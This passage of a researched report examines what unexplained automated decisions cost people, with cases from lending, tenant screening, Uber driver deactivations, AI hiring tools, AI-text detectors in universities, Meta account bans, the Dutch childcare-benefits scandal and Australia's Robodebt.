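Clemens, Perry and another patient in the UnitedHealth case, William Hull, have died since the families filed their complaint in 2024, and representatives of their estates have replaced them in the lawsuit. All three were older people who had needed care after a hospital stay, so their deaths alone do not show that a refusal was to blame. The contract claims do not require the court to decide what caused the deaths.

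The shortage of evidence is also a weak reason to think patients are safe. A family that never learns of a projection has no reason to connect it with a fall at home, and a doctor who gets no alert may not realize a model has missed a case.

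## What do unexplained decisions cost borrowers and workers?

When a lender refuses a loan or a platform closes a driver's account, the decision itself costs the person money. Giving no reason can add to the loss, because the person can't fix the problem or look elsewhere in time. Fines and settlements show that the sums can be large but seldom show how much of the loss came from the missing reason.

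### How a refusal becomes a loss

Suppose a borrower applies for a $20,000 car loan at 9% interest, to be repaid over five years. The lender turns her down without giving a usable reason, and she borrows from another lender at 14%. Her monthly payment is about $465 instead of $415, and she pays roughly $3,000 more over the five years.

A true explanation might have saved her that money, depending on the reason. If her credit file listed a stranger's debt, she could have had it removed. If she was using too much of the credit on her cards, she could have paid some off and reapplied. If the lender gave little weight to freelance income, she could have applied to one that looks at bank statements. If someone had misread her payslip, she could have appealed before the seller found another buyer. But if her income was too low for the repayments, she would have faced the same choice between an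 expensive loan and no loan, however good the explanation.

In a study the US Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in 2012, about 1,000 people reviewed their credit reports with an expert's help and disputed the errors they found. About 13% then saw their credit score change, and 5% moved into a better risk category, which usually means a lower interest rate. These people could see what was in their files, but a borrower who is told only that her score is too low may not know to check hers for errors.

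Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence in Consumer Lending* explains that US lenders must state the actual reason for refusing a customer credit, partly so that the refusal does less damage to the customer's chances of getting credit later.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. They filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher than his. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's. Hansson said customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. After his posts spread, his wife's limit went up to match his.

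Goldman Sachs issued the card and set the limits. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the bank, examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Goldman gave the department lawful reasons for the decisions customers had complained about, such as income, debts and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal limits, but the bank assessed each person separately. Someone who had mainly used a spouse's card could have a much thinner credit history than the spouse.

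The department did criticize the companies' customer service and lack of transparency. This was an example of what Müller calls shallow opacity, because the bank could find the reasons for its decisions, but customers and the staff they spoke to did not have them.

Nobody has published an estimate of what the lower limits cost. They reduce borrowing power, and they can also make the next loan more expensive, because credit scores usually treat heavy use of available credit as a sign of risk. A person who owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit is using half of the available credit, while the same debt on a $20,000 limit uses 5%.

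With a good explanation, a customer could have learned to start building a credit history in her own name, and many women might not have believed that the bank had given them lower limits because of their sex. The explanation would not have raised anyone's limit that day. Goldman had also made customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, a rule it later dropped. That wait could have harmed a customer whose limit was based on a mistake more than the lack of an explanation did.

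### AI underwriting in 2025 and 2026

Lenders have since begun to judge applicants on more than their credit files. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how this works for an applicant with a "thin file", someone who pays the rent and bills on time but has never had a loan or a credit card. With the applicant's permission, the lender collects a year of bank transactions and reduces them to features such as average income, how much the income varies, how often the account is overdrawn and how much money is left each month. A model then scores the applicant on these features.

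Using AI to analyze bank transactions can help people whom older methods shut out. A self-employed worker with uneven income may keep savings and never miss a bill, and a model can detect this in the transactions. According to International Banker, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, found that such data can predict defaults significantly better, especially for groups whose credit scores are a poor guide. PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers* reports that in September 2026 the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr urged lenders to use AI and cash-flow data to find borrowers with criminal records whose finances are sounder than their files suggest.

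"You have no credit history" is a true and clear reason for refusing a loan, but the refusal harms an applicant with little credit history just as much as an unexplained one. A more complex model might approve the same person. This is a serious argument against simply requiring lenders to go back to simpler methods.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that the rent and employment records lenders now use can act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a feature that stands in for something the lender is not allowed to consider, such as race or sex. A gap in employment, for instance, may reflect maternity leave. An applicant who hears only that her score was low cannot point this out, because she doesn't know that the gap counted against her.

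A borrower's rights also depend on how the lender got the record. PYMNTS notes that if a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it. The borrower then knows where to dispute an error, such as a rent payment that a landlord wrongly marked as late. If the lender got the same rent history some other way, she may not know where to dispute the error, even though it does her the same harm.

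Regulators can look for unfair refusals without examining the model, by comparing outcomes for different groups. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) reported that this may be the only method when lenders treat their algorithms as trade secrets. In November 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to stop using such statistics to look for unintentional bias under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Consumer groups said this would make discrimination worse. By June 2026 lenders were preparing for a new fair-lending rule. Forbes' *New Fair-Lending Rule Leaves AI Mortgage Lenders Exposed This July* (2026) reported that lawyers at one firm thought the rule brought enforcement back to what the statute says, while the head of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition called it "a major step back".

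The advocacy group Better Markets argued that a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignores the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants lenders to explain every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent auditors to examine the models.

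These are warnings about what could happen. It is hard to count the creditworthy people AI models have refused, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. To find its mistaken refusals, a lender would have to approve some applicants the model rejects, or check whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

### A tenant-screening settlement

In October 2023 TransUnion and its tenant-screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million, including $11 million for renters and a $4 million penalty, to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission and the CFPB. The agencies said that the subsidiary's reports to landlords included sealed eviction records and listed some eviction cases more than once.

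The agencies also accused the company of withholding the names of the outside firms that supplied the records. A renter who found a false eviction in her report could dispute it with TransUnion but did not know which firm had sold TransUnion the record. That firm might sell the same record to another screening company, and she could lose another apartment and another application fee because of an error she thought she had fixed.

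Some of these losses would have happened even if every report had named its sources, because the landlord saw the false record first. Naming the supplier would have helped mainly with later applications. The $11 million is a negotiated sum, so it does not measure what renters lost in fees, higher rents or time without a home.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

An Uber driver who loses access to their account cannot work. According to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Uber's software monitored European drivers' trips and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, and blocked accounts without a person looking at the case.

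Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. Sterling gives two examples in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*: the software flagged a driver as having taken a detour to inflate the fare, or as having accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary block, and the Dutch regulator says that drivers whose ratings stayed low sometimes lost their accounts permanently.

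The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization, complained to CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of the drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the number of drivers as 171. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine so far under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

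The authority found two violations. Uber had let software alone make decisions with serious consequences for drivers. It had also not adequately informed them that automated decision-making was in use or how it worked, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The law entitles drivers to meaningful information about the logic of such a system and its likely consequences, which a message that the account is closed does not provide. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

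Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company calls the fine disproportionate. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation for any reason. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" closes accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would imply that it once did. That may only be loose paraphrase, but the appeal court may have to settle whether it did. The authority agrees that Uber has stopped the violations.

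The two sides also disagree about the scale. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 because of low ratings. That figure covers only one year of the period and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own count, so drivers' total lost income is unknown. A driver who clears €120 a day would lose €840 during a one-week suspension and still owe payments on the car.

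The size of the fine is a poor measure of those losses. Under the GDPR a fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and this one is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion. The published summary does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the lack of information. The closest available figure for the lack of information alone is the €10 million that the authority fined Uber in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, which the company is also contesting. Neither fine compensates the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation, which might produce the first estimate of their lost income.

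An explanation might have kept some of these drivers at work. If Uber had identified the trip, a driver wrongly suspected of padding a fare could have answered quickly, for example by showing that the usual road was closed. For him, the lack of a reason may account for most of the lost days. A driver who had cheated would have lost the income anyway. A driver with low ratings usually knows that passengers have marked him down, so hearing that his average fell below the threshold would tell him little. He would have gained more from a warning while he still had time to improve, or from a reviewer who could discount unfair ratings.

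Drivers also have to know that they can ask for a person to review an automated decision. PPC Land reports that in a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of that right.

### Rejected job applications

The evidence on AI hiring is weaker, although many more people are involved. Rejected applicants rarely learn whether software screened them out, because employers seldom tell them.

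One of the few cases with a clear cause involved a simple rule. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by submitting the same application twice with different birth dates, in effect making her own counterfactual explanation. The software rejected the application with the earlier birth date, and the other one got her an interview. In 2023 the company, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants, or less than $1,825 each on average.

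Most applicants can't run such a test, because a trained model may respond to many details at once. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He is suing Workday for discrimination, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the claims and says its customers make the hiring decisions. It told the court that its software had processed 1.1 billion rejections during the period in question. That figure indicates how many people the case could concern, but not how many of the rejections were wrong or even involved AI.

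A lawsuit filed in January 2026 against another supplier, Eightfold, is more directly about explanation. Two job seekers argue that the company's ratings of applicants are consumer reports, like the ones that lenders and landlords buy. If the court agrees, applicants would be able to see their ratings and dispute mistakes.

In a 2021 survey by Harvard Business School and Accenture, 88% of employers agreed that their systems screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description. This is employers' opinion of simpler filters, and it does not show how many people missed out on a job because of them. AI can also help applicants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in 2025 and found that those interviewed by an AI voice system got 12% more job offers than those interviewed by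 a person. Human recruiters made the decisions in both groups, so the experiment did not test automatic rejections.

Researchers have had trouble getting better data. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In 2024, a team that included Cornell University researchers checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law or that it was not required to publish one.

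A job also differs from a loan because only one person can have it. If 100 people apply, 99 will be rejected even if the employer explains its decisions well. A better explanation might help one of them show that the software misread a degree certificate and get the job, but then someone else loses it. Explanations can help applicants more generally by saving them wasted effort. For example, someone who learns that their license has expired can renew it before sending 50 more applications.

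### Putting a figure on the missing reason

The credit-report study comes closest to measuring losses, but it measured how correcting errors changed people's scores. TransUnion and iTutorGroup negotiated the amounts they agreed to pay in their settlements. The regulator based Uber's fine, which is still under appeal, on the company's turnover rather than on drivers' losses, which are unknown. Mobley's losses are still only alleged.

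A lender could directly measure how much unexplained refusals harm applicants. It could give some refused applicants, chosen at random, a detailed and faithful reason and give the others its usual notice, then compare how many in each group corrected an error or got a loan elsewhere, and at what interest rate. Both groups would have been refused, so any difference would come from the explanation.

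Few people will work out their losses, because a single refusal often costs too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The Austrian customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which went to the EU's highest court, was refused a phone contract worth about €10 a month.

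## What do unexplained accusations and refusals do to people's reputations and mental health?

An automated accusation can damage a person's reputation even if it costs them no money, and it is harder to answer when nobody will explain its basis. The best-documented cases involve students whose universities accused them of cheating based on AI-text detectors, and people whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta closed for alleged child sexual exploitation.

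### Students accused by AI detectors

An AI-text detector is a model that estimates from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, added one in 2023.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that Madeleine, a final-year nursing student at Australian Catholic University, received an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern" that accused her of using AI on an assignment. The university asked her to explain in writing why this might have happened. It took six months to clear her. In the meantime her transcript said "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate nursing job.

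A paramedic student at the same university got a report that marked 84% of his essay as written by AI. When he asked for more evidence, staff sent him his original essay, the same document without the highlighting.

Internal records listed nearly 6,000 suspected misconduct cases at the university in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any that relied on Turnitin's detector alone. But Bergin reports that emails and other documents indicate staff regularly relied on the detector alone. The university dropped it in March 2025.

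Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, had to go to court over a history essay he wrote in fall 2024 with help from tutors in the university's program for autistic students. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* reports that Turnitin's detector gave the essay a score of 100%. Adelphi sent him to a plagiarism workshop, and a second offense could have led to expulsion. In January 2026, more than a year after he wrote the essay, a judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to remove it from his record, according to Newsday. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026) explains that courts in this kind of lawsuit consider whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. The ruling is therefore mainly about how Adelphi reached its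 decision and does not settle how accurate the detector is.

Other students never clear their names. The Young Reporter's *AI detection tools spark false plagiarism fears among university students* describes a nursing student in Hong Kong who failed a course because of a detector, lost his appeal and had to retake it.

Some students may face a higher risk of false accusation than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts similar suspicions among autistic writers, and one student thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. But *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points to evidence that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased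 against non-native speakers. A university that uses a detector therefore needs to test that product on its own students' writing.

### Why a detector's score is hard to rebut

An ordinary plagiarism report shows the text that the student supposedly copied, so the student can argue that the phrase is common or that they cited the source. An AI detector has no source to show. Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of the text AI wrote, not how likely it is that the student cheated.

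The likelihood that a flagged student cheated depends on facts missing from the detector's report. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and 100 of them had AI write theirs. A detector that catches 80% of those essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 80 students who cheated and 9 who didn't. If it wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will flag 90 innocent students, more than half of the accused, and each will get the same report as in the first case.

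Detectors also often can't distinguish essays written by AI from essays students wrote with AI help that the rules may allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that commercial detectors often flag both at high rates, while people willing to cheat can run their text through software designed to evade detection.

Students therefore have to prove their authorship in some other way, and the evidence they offer can count against them. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student in England whose first language was not English and who told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, later found the student's complaint partly justified.

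Delay makes authorship harder to prove. In OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student got zero after failing to show a good understanding of their coursework in an oral examination. The student said they had forgotten parts of it because so much time had passed since they submitted it. The ombudsman upheld the complaint. In another complaint it upheld, the student pointed out that the same software had flagged one of their earlier essays, and that the university had accepted that they wrote it.

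A more specific accusation is easier to answer. According to another OIA summary, a university said a postgraduate's essay contained invented references. The student could respond by supplying the real sources and earlier drafts, although the university still upheld the allegation.

A faithful explanation of the detector's output might not help much. Suppose the software correctly reported that it flagged an essay because the wording was predictable. The student could not dispute that, and it would not show who wrote the essay. An accused student needs evidence about authorship, which the detector doesn't have.

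### Accounts closed for alleged child exploitation

On July 2, 2025, Natalia, a pediatric intensive care nurse in California, received a notice that her account "or activity on it" broke Meta's rules on "child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity." ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025) reports that she lost 15 years of memories stored on Facebook. Meta also disabled her boyfriend's contracting business page, which was connected to her email address, on a day when about five customers were contacting him. Her appeal had not succeeded when ABC7 published the story.

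More than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans, many of them over the same accusation. In BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*, Lucia, a 21-year-old Texan who hopes to work in juvenile justice, describes losing her account for just over two weeks. Meta did not tell her which post had broken the rules. She wondered whether its software had misjudged a photo of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. Meta restored the account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

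Ryan, a former teacher in London, lost his Instagram account in May 2025 and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram apologized and restored the account. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again, this time from both Instagram and Facebook. He got Facebook back two days later, but not Instagram. He told the BBC that he felt isolated and worried that the police would "knock on the door".

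Followers can see that an account has closed but not why, so the damage to reputation in these cases is partly a fear that people might learn of the accusation. The lost business and lost contact are more concrete. Meta did not comment on the cases, so AI's role in each ban is unconfirmed, though Instagram says AI is central to how it reviews content. Ryan's case also suggests that human review does not always catch the mistake.

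People who don't know which post Meta objects to can't explain that it was a family photo or that someone else posted it. Searching their own posts may not help, because from July 2025 Meta's guidelines allowed it to disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). Some users couldn't search because the ban had locked them out of their own material.

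Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that she sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. If Meta had told her what the material was and when it appeared, she could have said immediately that she had not posted it. Uber drivers whom software blocked for suspected fraud had the same difficulty answering the accusation when they did not know which trip it concerned.

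Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualized comments and imagery relating to children. It has a good reason to keep some details of how it finds such accounts secret, since real offenders could use them to avoid detection. But telling a user which post led to the ban would reveal much less than publishing the detection methods.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, received more than 750 public comments when it took its first case about a permanent ban. Many came from people who said they had never received an explanation or could not appeal. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board upheld the ban on a man who had threatened a journalist. It also said that users should get detailed reasons when Meta disables their accounts, including what part automation played. The Board found that even the published rules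 were inconsistent, with one page setting a 30-day restriction after five violations and another after ten.

Meta told The New York Times that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If so, they spare some people a false accusation, which is better than explaining it to them afterward. But the number of remaining mistakes can't be determined from that percentage, and the people affected still need a way to answer the accusation. In March 2026, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for deletion. Hanson runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review.

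### How much distress do accusations cause?

In *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, Curtis and White (2026) report on a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom had faced a formal investigation. In a questionnaire about how they had felt at the time, more than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety, with scores in the top 2% for the general population, and half reported severe depression symptoms. Only three were in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress.

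Longer investigations made the distress worse. One student, whose case took about six weeks, moved back home because they could not function. Benefit claimants whom governments wrongly accused of fraud have given similar testimony.

Curtis and White think the allegations were the most likely cause. But the students were recalling past feelings, and nobody had measured their anxiety before the investigation. The sample also covered every kind of misconduct and may include students who did cheat, so it can't separate the distress of being accused from any added by not knowing the grounds.

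AI detectors may worry students whom nobody has accused. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) analyzed Reddit posts and found that negative emotion was about 19 percentage points more common in students' posts about detectors than in their other posts. One student feared that false results would fill the year with "awful grades". People often post because they are upset, so these figures do not show how most students feel.

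### Hermeneutic harm

Some of this distress may come from being unable to understand what happened. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) define hermeneutic harm as "emotional and psychological pain" that results from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. They treat it as a secondary harm, one that arises from trying to deal with an earlier event. If someone mugs you, the mugging is the primary harm and any lasting trauma is secondary.

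Their account draws on psychological research into how people make sense of events. People have general expectations about how things happen and how others ought to treat them. When an event conflicts with those expectations, they can reinterpret the event or revise the expectations. Hermeneutic harm occurs when people remain unable to do either for a long time. Ryan, for example, could regard his first ban as a mistake that Instagram had corrected, but the second ban made that hard to believe.

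When another person causes the harm, people also want to know who did it and why. Rebera and colleagues cite Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa. She told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

They apply the idea to AI through five invented scenarios. In the first, a company rejects a highly qualified job applicant, and its staff can say only that an AI system weighed a huge number of data points. In the second, a bank refuses a business owner a loan and sends her an enormous technical file. The bank's IT team goes through it with her but can't say how particular parts of her application affected the result.

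In the third scenario, a bank manager meets the same business owner, explains the refusal clearly, answers her objections and suggests other sources of credit. The owner may be able to accept the decision even if she disagrees with the bank's criteria. Rebera and colleagues argue that the manager's manner matters as well as the content of the explanation, because it shows the owner that the bank respects her. They doubt an AI system could fully do the same.

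In the last two scenarios, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because braking would probably cause a pile-up, and an autonomous weapon kills hundreds of civilians while attacking a target who turns out not to be there. The injured pedestrian and the bereaved families might know exactly how the system reached its decision and still be unable to accept that a machine had weighed those lives that way. Rebera and colleagues therefore conclude that hermeneutic harm would persist even if researchers solved every problem of technical opacity.

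The conclusion is sound, but it matters less for loans and bans than it may seem. The victims in the last two scenarios already have the explanation but lack a justification they can accept. Rebera and colleagues think a suitable explanation could plausibly resolve the problem for the job applicant and the business owner. Their examples show how the harm can arise but not how often it does.

### Experiments on automated refusals

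In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues had people read about automated decisions, such as a refused loan, each with one of four kinds of explanation: how much each input counted, what change would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same categories. Among 325 people who each saw only one kind, the kind of explanation made no clear difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw all four kinds, and they tended to rate decisions as least fair when the explanation was a similar past case. In a laboratory study with 19 people, some objected to a system judging them by generalizations.

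These experiments compared explanations with one another, not with giving no explanation. Jakob Schoeffer, Niklas Kuehl and Yvette Machowski came closer in *"There Is Not Enough Information"* (2022), which gave 400 people different amounts of information about an automated loan decision. People who received more information rated the system as fairer in how it informed them, and those who gave higher ratings also tended to trust it more. The first result is unsurprising because the rating partly measured whether people thought they had enough information.

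An explanation may not make the process itself seem fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues tested how explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision affected 267 people's perceptions of fairness. Explanations improved people's ratings of the information, and the right to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either.

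In 2020, Ruotong Wang, F. Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu asked nearly 600 online workers about an algorithm that awards a special status on the platform where they find jobs. Workers rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favor, and this affected their ratings more than being told it was very biased against certain groups.

All four projects measured opinions about fairness, mostly of imagined decisions. Differences in fairness ratings cannot be used to estimate how long people would feel anxious, and volunteers who read about a refused loan had not been refused one themselves. The experiments support giving people reasons and a way to object, but they do not show how much distress this would prevent after a real refusal.

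### Explanations that only soothe

An explanation can make people feel better even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had researchers ask to cut ahead of people at a photocopier.

| Reason given | Agreed when the researcher had 5 pages | Agreed when the researcher had 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
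| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For a small favor, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a larger favor, it had no effect.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a meal recommendation app that gave them either no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. However, each group had roughly ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The photocopier results also suggest that people may be harder to satisfy when they have more to lose.

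Rebera and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They argue that an account of events can help someone make sense of them if it is coherent and fits what the person already believes, and that its truth matters less. A false explanation could therefore relieve hermeneutic harm. That relief may be worth having if the refusal was correct and final. But a borrower who accepts a plausible false reason may never look for the error in her file, and a lender that judges its refusal letters by how few people complain could end up preferring false reasons.

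### What incident counts leave out

Public databases of AI incidents record some of this distress but are a poor guide to how common it is. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI, counts the 2025 Meta bans as one incident and links to one report, the ABC7 story, but the BBC alone heard from more than 500 people. A petition against the bans had over 36,000 signatures when the BBC reported on it and over 60,000 by July 2026, although a signature does not prove that Meta wrongly banned the person who signed.

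*Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an OECD entry in another incident monitor, lists personal distress as a harm, along with lost photos and disrupted businesses. AI wrote the entry's summary from news coverage, and the OECD says the summary should not be taken as its official view. According to the entry, automated systems likely caused the bans, but it does not establish this for each account.

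*Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 social media posts by students who said their teachers had falsely accused them of using AI. About 90% of the posts were negative in tone. Nobody checked whether the accusations were false.

Wrongful inferences about a person's character or health are even harder to count, because the person may never learn of them. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) asked 400 students what harm they would expect if AI inferred traits such as personality or cognitive disability and used them to judge students or job candidates. The students expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation in some of these situations, but the survey did not measure how often these harms occur.

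Formal complaints also undercount the problem. OIA's *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* says the student ombudsman still receives few complaints about AI, though it understands that cases inside universities are rising. The note suggests that students may be less likely to complain when a university treats a first or minor offense as a chance to teach them the rules. An innocent student who receives only a warning may also decide it isn't worth contesting.

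## What do opaque systems cost governments, companies and the economy?

The costs of opaque systems are easiest to find in public benefits, because governments that wrongly demanded money from people later had to calculate what they owed them. The Netherlands, Australia and the US state of Michigan each made wrongful demands on tens of thousands of people. The totals they owed include the costs of bad rules and wrong decisions as well as the cost of failing to explain those decisions.

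### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model learned from past cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no information about why an application had scored high, so they had to look for a reason themselves.

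Parents knew even less. The authority sent many of them letters stopping their benefit or demanding it back without telling them what they had done wrong, and some who later asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Until October 2019, the authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule, with the approval of the country's highest administrative court. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid her own €500 share might have to repay all €10,000. If officials decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her an affordable payment plan.

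A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later. Families had fallen deep into debt, and some had lost their homes. More than 2,000 children of affected parents had gone into care since 2015, though a 2022 comparison by Statistics Netherlands did not find that the scandal had made this more likely. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who recently returned to their parents from a foster family. The government promised to reassess the files of all such children but is not doing so for now.

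The model caused only part of this. Officials chose many of the families by investigating whole childminding agencies, and the all-or-nothing rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. With a clear letter, a parent who had only left out a receipt might have avoided the debt, but the authority would still have demanded everything back from one who had missed a payment.

The government had spent about €6.9 billion on redress by the end of 2025 and expected to need no more than €11.6 billion in all, according to its answers to parliament in the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). It had recognized 43,753 parents as victims, and those who completed the full assessment received about €40,400 on average. Total spending was about €158,000 per recognized victim, nearly four times that payment, because it also covered paying off debts, compensating further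 damage, providing support and examining the claims of people who were turned down.

Some of the money goes toward reconstructing what happened. The agency in charge has supplied 13,547 redacted case files, which range from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand. In 2025, each file took an average of 91 days to prepare. Courts have ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed the deadline 14,083 times. If the tax authority had recorded and shared its reasons at the start, some of this work would probably have been unnecessary.

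The government may also have compensated many people it never harmed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that officials had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000, so the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million. The finance ministry replied that nobody can reach a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. The government does not plan to ask for the money back.

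Redress is also slow. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027, but in September 2026 the main foundation handling claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month when it needed at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used income averaging rather than a trained model. From 2015 the welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the income people had reported every fortnight while on benefits with the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or bank records, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which employers often gave as the whole year.

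Take someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| On benefits | No | Yes |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The yearly total was A$26,000 either way. But averaging made it look as if the person had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, so the system issued a demand for repayment of some of the benefit.

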